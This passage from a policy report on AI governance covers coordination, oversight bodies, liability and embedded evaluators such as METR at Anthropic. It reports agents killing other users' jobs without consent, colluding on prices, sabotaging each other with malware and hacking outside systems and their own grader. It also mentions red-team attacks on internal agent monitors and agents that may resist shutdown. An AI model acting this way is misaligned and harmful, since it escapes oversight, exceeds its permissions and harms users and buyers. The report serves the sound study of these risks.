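Even developers that want to coordinate may need a public authority to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will require government support.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Fines and reputation work only if somebody knows which developer was careful. A fast developer has an incentive to call itself careful, since the claim is easy to make and the evidence is in its own records. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in each company the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable.

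Verification doesn't necessarily need a new institution, since developers can invite evaluators in by contract, as Anthropic has done. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf objects that they are there because the government requires them, and argues that monitoring without that force doesn't work. This is too sweeping, because an invited evaluator can still find and publish something useful. But the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse, so voluntary checks will tend to cover the careful ones. A refusal would be a warning sign, but it would help only if customers and investors acted on it.

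### Who may write the rules

One argument for an outside institution is that the rules for agents will affect people who never chose to use one, so it matters who writes them, even if a developer would write good ones. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how AI is used. Karpf doubts that Amodei's plan provides this, arguing that its proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them if they got in its way.

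An expert body has no automatic claim to public consent either. The Just Security article proposes overseers that are independent of both companies and governments, and offers Meta's Oversight Board as an imperfect model. Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only funder of the trust that pays for the board. Members now recruit their own successors. The board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. Self-selection may prevent Meta from choosing members, but it also gives the public no say, and an elected legislature has a better claim to speak for everyone. The article responds that governments abuse such powers too. It cites Gabon's suspension of Facebook and TikTok, partly over "false information", and the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

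Legitimacy is therefore a strong argument against letting developers make the rules, but a weaker argument for any particular replacement. Stan Karanasios, an information systems professor who wants an international body modelled on those for aviation and nuclear energy, argues that even an imperfect instrument would be better than trusting AI companies (Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026)). That is true if the body adds to the companies' own checks, but less clear if its approval leads everyone else to stop checking.

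### Harm between agents of different owners

Some failures appear only when agents meet, and no single owner or developer may see the whole encounter.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated 77 such situations in four settings, using up to five models. Users with different goals drew on one limited resource, and not everyone could have what they wanted. The researchers compared a single agent acting for all the users with a team in which every user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. They usually ran each situation 20 times per arrangement. The results for two Claude models in three of the settings were:

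| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Share of best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

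In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, and the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid without having read it. In the computing budget setting, many agents in large teams never acted. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

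Simple measures often helped. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% for simply trying again. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the single agent. A clinic or a delivery platform can impose such measures on its own system without a regulator telling it how. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents meet without any planning, nobody may be in a position to impose them.

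Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams with one owner, one model and a common task. In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers compared a lone agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, running each set-up about 30 times per model. The share of cases caught was lower for the team, by 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, involving a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap between the team and the lone agent was smallest for Mythos Preview,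 at three points, and was 12 to 17 points for the other models.

Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it less often than lone agents did. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the lone agent's average advantage across models fell from 24 points to 4. The link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker for the recommender. Reviews and group chat did not reliably help, but appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification mostly did.

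The experiment shows that a certificate based on testing one agent could be badly misleading about a team of agents. It is less informative about how a regulator would perform, because the safety lead could edit any file in a project with a single owner, and no proposed body would have such power over agents on the open internet.

Two further experiments tested agents with separate interests. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight selling agents, each told to maximise its own profit, agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny through public listings. Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same software, and they sabotaged one another with increasingly aggressive malware. Most runs with two older models ended in a lockout or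 never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Better training may therefore remove some of these conflicts, but not necessarily the price-fixing, which benefits every owner at the buyers' expense.

These simulations do not show how often such failures happen outside the laboratory, or that a public body would prevent them. The researchers built the conflicts into the tasks, and in *Worse Together* the single agent also had every user's information in one place, which explains part of its advantage. Neither that study nor *Aligning AI Teams* tested a market with agents from rival developers. Both studies had support from Anthropic's fellowship programme and involved Anthropic researchers, which is evidence against the claim that developers will not look for these problems. The evidence best supports shared technical rules for settings where agents interact, and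 some way to combine records from different owners. A platform or an industry group could provide much of this.

Sharing information will not always be enough. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents learned that one of two services was working again. When they all chose it, the other went unused, and the group finished fewer jobs than it would have by choosing at random in the right proportions.

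### Why the usual remedies may fail

When people delegate work to others whose conduct they can't fully observe, they face what economists call the principal-agent problem. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt argues that all three may fail when the agent is software.

A bonus can't motivate a program that has no interest in money. A developer could give it that interest, but doing so would create the conflict between agent and owner that bonuses are meant to resolve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which a bonus would not fix.

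Monitoring agents is difficult because they work faster than people can follow and may do things nobody expects. An agent is also of little use if a person has to check every step. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they may share the same faults. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent in one real incident had tried to report or stop the others.

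Punishment is no more effective, because an agent does not fear fines, prison or disgrace. Shutting an agent down may be costly if a business depends on it, and some agents may resist.

The argument is incomplete because the law can punish the people and companies behind the agent. Companies can't go to prison either, yet fines and lawsuits still influence them, and a developer that fears for its reputation can train its agents accordingly. Kolt accepts much of this and proposes clearer liability for those who build, run and use agents, along with better ways to see what agents are doing. Courts could handle most of the liability but are less suited to monitoring agents, since a court normally acts only after someone has been hurt and has worked out whom to sue.

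## The case against a new outside body

Some opponents of a new body want developers to govern themselves, while others want courts and existing regulators to treat AI like any other product. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, holds both views. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said developers were responsible for safety and suggested that fears of harm were overblown, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

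### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the clearest official statement of self-governance so far. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and an order of the same day told federal agencies to use it. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and commits each to four layers of "controls and audits":

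1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
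4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The text acknowledges that laws may one day require the same steps, but it names no penalty or enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

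The accord goes beyond self-assessment, since its third layer brings in outsiders. But each company picks its own auditor, and depending on the terms, the audit may still count as first-party checking. The board committee can hear bad news without relying on managers who want to release on time. But its members are company directors, with no particular duty to outsiders such as a wholesaler whose orders are deleted by someone else's agent.

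The clause on hacking is the most relevant to agents. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects it to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems from test environments.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu read Sacks's statement as a declaration that the job was done (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Founders and investors at a San Francisco technology week were much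 more enthusiastic about the government's hands-off approach (ABC News, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026).

Voluntary pledges have a mixed record in AI. Researchers scored companies on the commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, and the results ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Companies are still making new pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" by early December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles.

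### Company safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

The accord builds on arrangements that developers already had. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes technical reports on how its members manage severe risks, but it does not license or punish them. Its report on outside assessment describes practices that members use or are considering, not standards they must meet. The forum acknowledges that members differ in what they want from outside assessors and how they use them, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

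Each developer's own safety framework matters more than the forum's reports. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

A framework usually works in two stages. Suppose a developer decides an agent would be dangerous if it could break into a well-defended company network without human help. In the first stage, the developer's staff test whether the agent can break into practice networks. If it clearly fails, this part of the framework does not delay the release. If it succeeds, the developer adds safeguards, such as monitoring for attacks or limiting who can use the agent. In the second stage, staff test the safeguards and judge whether the remaining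 risk is acceptable, given how customers will use the agent.

Outsiders can help at both stages. They can repeat the developer's tests, which is most useful when a model scores just below a danger threshold. They can also try their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks.

The weakness of a developer's own framework is that the same company sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and makes the decision. It can also move the threshold, as Anthropic did when it dropped most of its earlier pledge. California's SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly by requiring large developers to publish any significant change to their frameworks, with reasons. It also allows penalties of up to $1 million against a large developer that breaks its framework. The developer still decides how demanding the framework is, and the law does not penalize it for choosing a weak one.

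### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Defenders of self-governance say that nobody outside a developer understands its models well enough to supervise them. Trump made this argument after the signing, telling reporters that the models were very complex and hard for someone from outside to get into. The argument has some merit. A small change in the wording of a prompt, or in the settings that control how random a model's answers are, can alter a test result, and the model's developers are more likely to know which changes matter.

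But the Frontier Model Forum cites the same sensitivity as a reason to let outsiders repeat tests, because they may try variations the developer's team did not, or find errors in how the team ran the original tests. It adds that outsiders are particularly useful in classified fields, where a developer may lack the necessary data. Even engineers who know their company's model better than anyone may know much less about nerve agents than a government laboratory does.

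The argument from speed is stronger. A developer can add a test on the day it discovers a new kind of failure, whereas the EU had to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were not ready. Through their regular meetings, the companies could spread a good practice within weeks, though they could also relax an inconvenient one just as quickly without an official's approval.

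The need for secrecy also constrains outside inspection. Repeating a test in full may expose trade secrets or require equipment that a company cannot share safely, and publishing a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons could itself help someone make one. Each person with access to a model's weights or internal records also gives thieves another target. These risks are a good reason to keep the number of inspectors small and vet them carefully, but not to have none, since Anthropic has already let METR's staff work inside the company.

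### Pauses that developers chose

Developers have sometimes held back when no law required it. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

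In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. The small effect is unsurprising, because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals are free to carry on.

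The delay could still be useful, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time. The estimate mainly illustrates the limits of acting alone, the same problem as in the two-developer game.

A voluntary pause also depends on whether a company's executives listen to their own staff. OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop itself, but on the day of the accord the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

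### Courts, existing regulators and resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument for treating AI like other inventions. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations took time to adapt. They argue that a more capable model does not become dangerous all at once, because businesses must first put it to use, and managers, insurers, courts and industry regulators can then control how they do so.

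Narayanan and Kapoor accept that accidents will happen and give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing them. They want regulation where market incentives for care are too weak. They doubt that anyone can make a model impossible to misuse, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email may be helping a salesperson or a fraudster. Email filters and staff training can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

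Narayanan and Kapoor call the general strategy resilience, meaning that society should be able to limit harm and recover from it. An hourly backup would have cut the Dutch wholesaler's loss from two days to perhaps an hour or two, and it would have worked equally well against a human error. They contrast resilience with restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, which they think would reduce competition and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. But they favour more transparency from developers and better evidence about failures, so their argument is mainly against licensing and tight control. A body that only collected incident reports would be compatible with much of it.

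One argument against a new outside body assumes that harm will arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that it will arise mostly where businesses use AI. The recent incidents in which models escaped from developers' tests fit this argument poorly, because no business had deployed the models and no industry regulator was responsible for them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) cites six months of "loss-of-control incidents" as evidence that once-hypothetical risks are now concrete.

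Sacks relies more on lawsuits. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. Sacks also rejected their request for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks argued that the frontier companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to withhold a product. One company can slow down without permission, but its rivals then have less reason to slow down.

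Europe is about to test part of the liability argument. From 9 December 2026, its revised product liability rules will treat stand-alone software as a product, so an injured person must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. This will help a patient injured by a faulty medical agent but not the Dutch wholesaler, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for business. The wholesaler would have to sue under national law and probably prove fault, using logs that belong to other companies.

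American courts have begun to hear such cases. Duball describes a class action over OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The claimants rely on California's computer fraud law and argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply. The warning supports both sides, because it suggests that developers take lawsuits seriously, but a company that can't predict what it will have to pay for can't easily work out how much care to take.

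For catastrophes that would cost more than a company could pay, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a stronger form of liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. Suppose that for every 10,000 accidents costing $1 million each, the same kind of carelessness causes one disaster costing $1 trillion. Spread over the smaller accidents, the disaster comes to

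$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million per accident.

A developer that expected to pay roughly $101 million for each accident, instead of $1 million, would have a reason to prevent the disaster. But American law makes such large awards difficult. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual loss, and here they would be a hundred times that loss. A judge would also need a credible estimate of how often small accidents turn into disasters, which is the sort of evidence that a testing or investigating body would produce.

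Not all opponents of new regulators want more lawsuits. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for technology, introduced the SANDBOX Act in 2025, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. The day after the accord, Cruz blocked a bill that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One blocked bill does not show that Cruz opposes liability in general, but it suggests that the argument for relying on the courts depends on legislators who may not pass the laws the courts would need.

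The Trump administration's plan for Congress also avoids a new authority. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the plan in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) as overriding state AI laws and promoting innovation without new regulatory bodies. If Congress adopted both parts, it could remove some of the existing law that the case against a new body relies on.

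Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, replies that reducing the risks will take strong liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete, because the harm from unsafe decisions falls on the public. On this view, liability and oversight work together.

### Objections to any new body

The objection shared across the political spectrum is that the largest companies could capture a new oversight body. Large developers have the most to gain from shaping the rules, and they have the staff to attend every consultation and jobs to offer officials afterwards. In August 2026, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House, and the result was a voluntary testing framework that the government kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

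Supporters of oversight can reply that this happened without a new body. An informal deal is easier to capture than an agency that must publish its rules, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework for much the same reason. Published records of meetings and waiting periods for officials who want to join developers would also help. These measures reduce the risk of capture but don't remove it, because a regulator will still need experts, and most of them work for the companies.

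The cost of audits falls most heavily on small developers. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.02% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $10 million in revenue 20%. The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies, as the Illinois audit law does. Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm that sells this kind of work, argues that requirements should match the risk, and that a process too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

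Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't monitor every copy or recall a faulty one, so a rule that required either would in effect ban open release. Advocates of oversight answer that models that can't be recalled are most in need of testing before release. That is a fair answer for the most capable models, but for the rest, the delay and expense of testing could outweigh the benefit, especially if users can download a similar model from a country with no such rule.

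A body that could stop a release would also hold considerable power over the economy and speech, and whoever controlled it might use that power against political opponents. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and the direction of policy since the accord make this a practical worry. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

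Yet governments can already put pressure on developers without a dedicated AI regulator. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered the president's case-by-case interventions worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Microsoft wants pre-release government testing to become mandatory "under the rule of law". A statute could limit what officials may demand, require them to give reasons and let developers appeal. But it might not restrain a determined president, and a permanent body would give such a president more staff and information to use.

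Approval can also make people less careful. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The accord makes this more likely because it does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different checks. Desai wants reports to state clearly what the assessors examined and what they left out. Her firm would benefit from stricter standards, but the proposal is still sensible. It would help ordinary users of agents less, because few of them will read the details of a report.

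Finally, a new body might write rules for systems that no longer exist by the time the rules take effect. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said after the accord that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals of a House task force, whose report was less than two years old. Supporters see this as a reason to create an institution that can revise its own rules, because a legislature has to pass a new statute to change technical details written into an old one. Microsoft proposes that governments set the requirements but build on standards already emerging in industry. Desai points to a certification scheme for agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter. A public body could work at that pace if the law set its aims and left the tests to its staff, but this would give unelected officials more discretion, which critics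 of concentrated power fear.

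## Outside evaluators admitted by agreement

A developer can agree to admit embedded outside evaluators and let them publish what they find. This requires no new law or institution, so it avoids most of the objections to a new regulator. However, the evaluators have only the powers that the agreement gives them.

### Amodei's proposal

The best-known version of the idea comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay in which Amodei called for slower development for two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents attacked outside systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same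 faults could seize control of computers across the whole internet.

Under the plan, developers first embed evaluators. Companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model.

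Earlier arrangements gave outsiders much less access. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also run its own tests on the model for ten business days. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them choose their methods.

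The heads of several rivals soon backed the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September links to posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Their support makes it more awkward for a large developer to refuse, but a post on social media doesn't settle what an evaluator may see or publish.

### The conditions its advocates set

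The forum is a network of outside evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, founded the forum and chairs it, and the letter now has more than 200 signatories. They include Arvind Narayanan, who argues against restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, so the idea appeals to some people who oppose licensing. The signatories set five minimum conditions:

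1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The developer may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
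4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

The fourth condition is the hardest to secure by agreement. A developer that dislikes a report can let the contract expire and give some other reason, and the evaluator would have trouble proving retaliation.

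AEF-1, which the forum had already published in December 2025, is a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. The letter's signatories offer it as an example of terms that could become standard and enforceable. Early adopters include the evaluators Transluce, SecureBio and METR. Their adoption helps make evaluations comparable, but the standard will achieve little unless developers accept it too.

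Advocates differ on what evaluators should do once admitted. Apollo Research proposes that they test developers' safety claims. If a company claimed to monitor every agent it runs internally, for example, an evaluator could search for agents that the monitoring missed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is the best place to start. Cotra argues that developers' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and that evaluators should therefore investigate like scientists and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

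Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from rapid progress, could join debates about standards. Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company that admitted it.

A METR review from before the embedding agreements gives some support to both approaches. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The claim was definite enough to test, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. The report relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and coarse answer options, and it counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed with the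 conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. Testing the claim therefore exposed weak reasoning, but METR needed new evidence to judge the risk. The review also shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer in public without being embedded there.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

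| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged, in Mowshowitz's judgement |
| Scope | Risk assessments; Amodei's essay also lists safety commitments, incidents and training | Whatever each agreement covers |
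| Payment | None; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | None to METR, which refuses payment for risk assessments |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so, and whether findings depended on it | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
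| Delay | METR's first report appeared a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish. It is also in early talks about bringing in Hugging Face, a company that another developer's agents have attacked.

METR's policy on payment is stricter than the letter requires. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. METR's *Updates* records funding commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably keep operating if any one developer stopped cooperating.

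The terms on publication are weaker. Anthropic described its right to redact as narrow, but for METR's first report the right covered any non-public information, which is much broader than the grounds listed in the letter. OpenAI's right to request a delay could also matter, because companies now replace their models every few months, and a report published after a model has been replaced is of little use to people who were deciding whether to rely on it.

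One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that four organisations with different skills are less likely to miss a problem than one organisation is. But an agreed scope can stop an investigation partway. If an assessor who may examine only the monitoring system finds that it failed because of a decision made during training, the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to investigate that decision.

### What other developers have done

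METR's work with other developers has mostly consisted of shorter exercises. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that agents used inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models wrote as they worked. METR says it has also worked with Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Google, Meta and xAI have since signed the White House accord, which lets each company decide how much to show its outside auditor.

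Short visits can still be productive. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October it published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. They could not have found them with only the public version of a model, because the monitoring systems run inside the companies.

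### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November 2026, METR published the first major result of embedding, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. This matters for oversight because faster development leaves less time to find and fix faults before the next model arrives.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They therefore started about a month before Amodei's essay appeared. Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI.

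METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure, and compared the index's growth before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
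|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic progressed nearly twice as fast as before. A multiple of 1.1 would mean that the pace barely changed. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

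METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the overall rate has doubled, then on a simple reading Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR considered the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. General news outlets, including Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported the headline figure the same day.

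In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

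Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because a report explaining how a leading developer had doubled its pace could help rivals do the same, which would defeat the purpose of Amodei's plan. Such redactions would probably also count as protecting intellectual property, one of the grounds the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories accept.

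The drawback is that outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Second opinions are most valuable in such cases. Although METR employs Cotra, its assessment therefore falls well short of Cotra's aim that readers should be able to form their own views.

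The problem may grow as evaluators get more access. METR reported that the companies in the February pilot had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Its longer stay at Anthropic produced a more detailed picture of one company, but with much heavier redactions. Two cases with different subjects can't establish a pattern, but deeper access will tend to give evaluators more information that a developer wants to keep secret.

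### What access by agreement can do

A second METR report from the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives the best evidence so far for embedding. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk.

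METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August report, which was less confident than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

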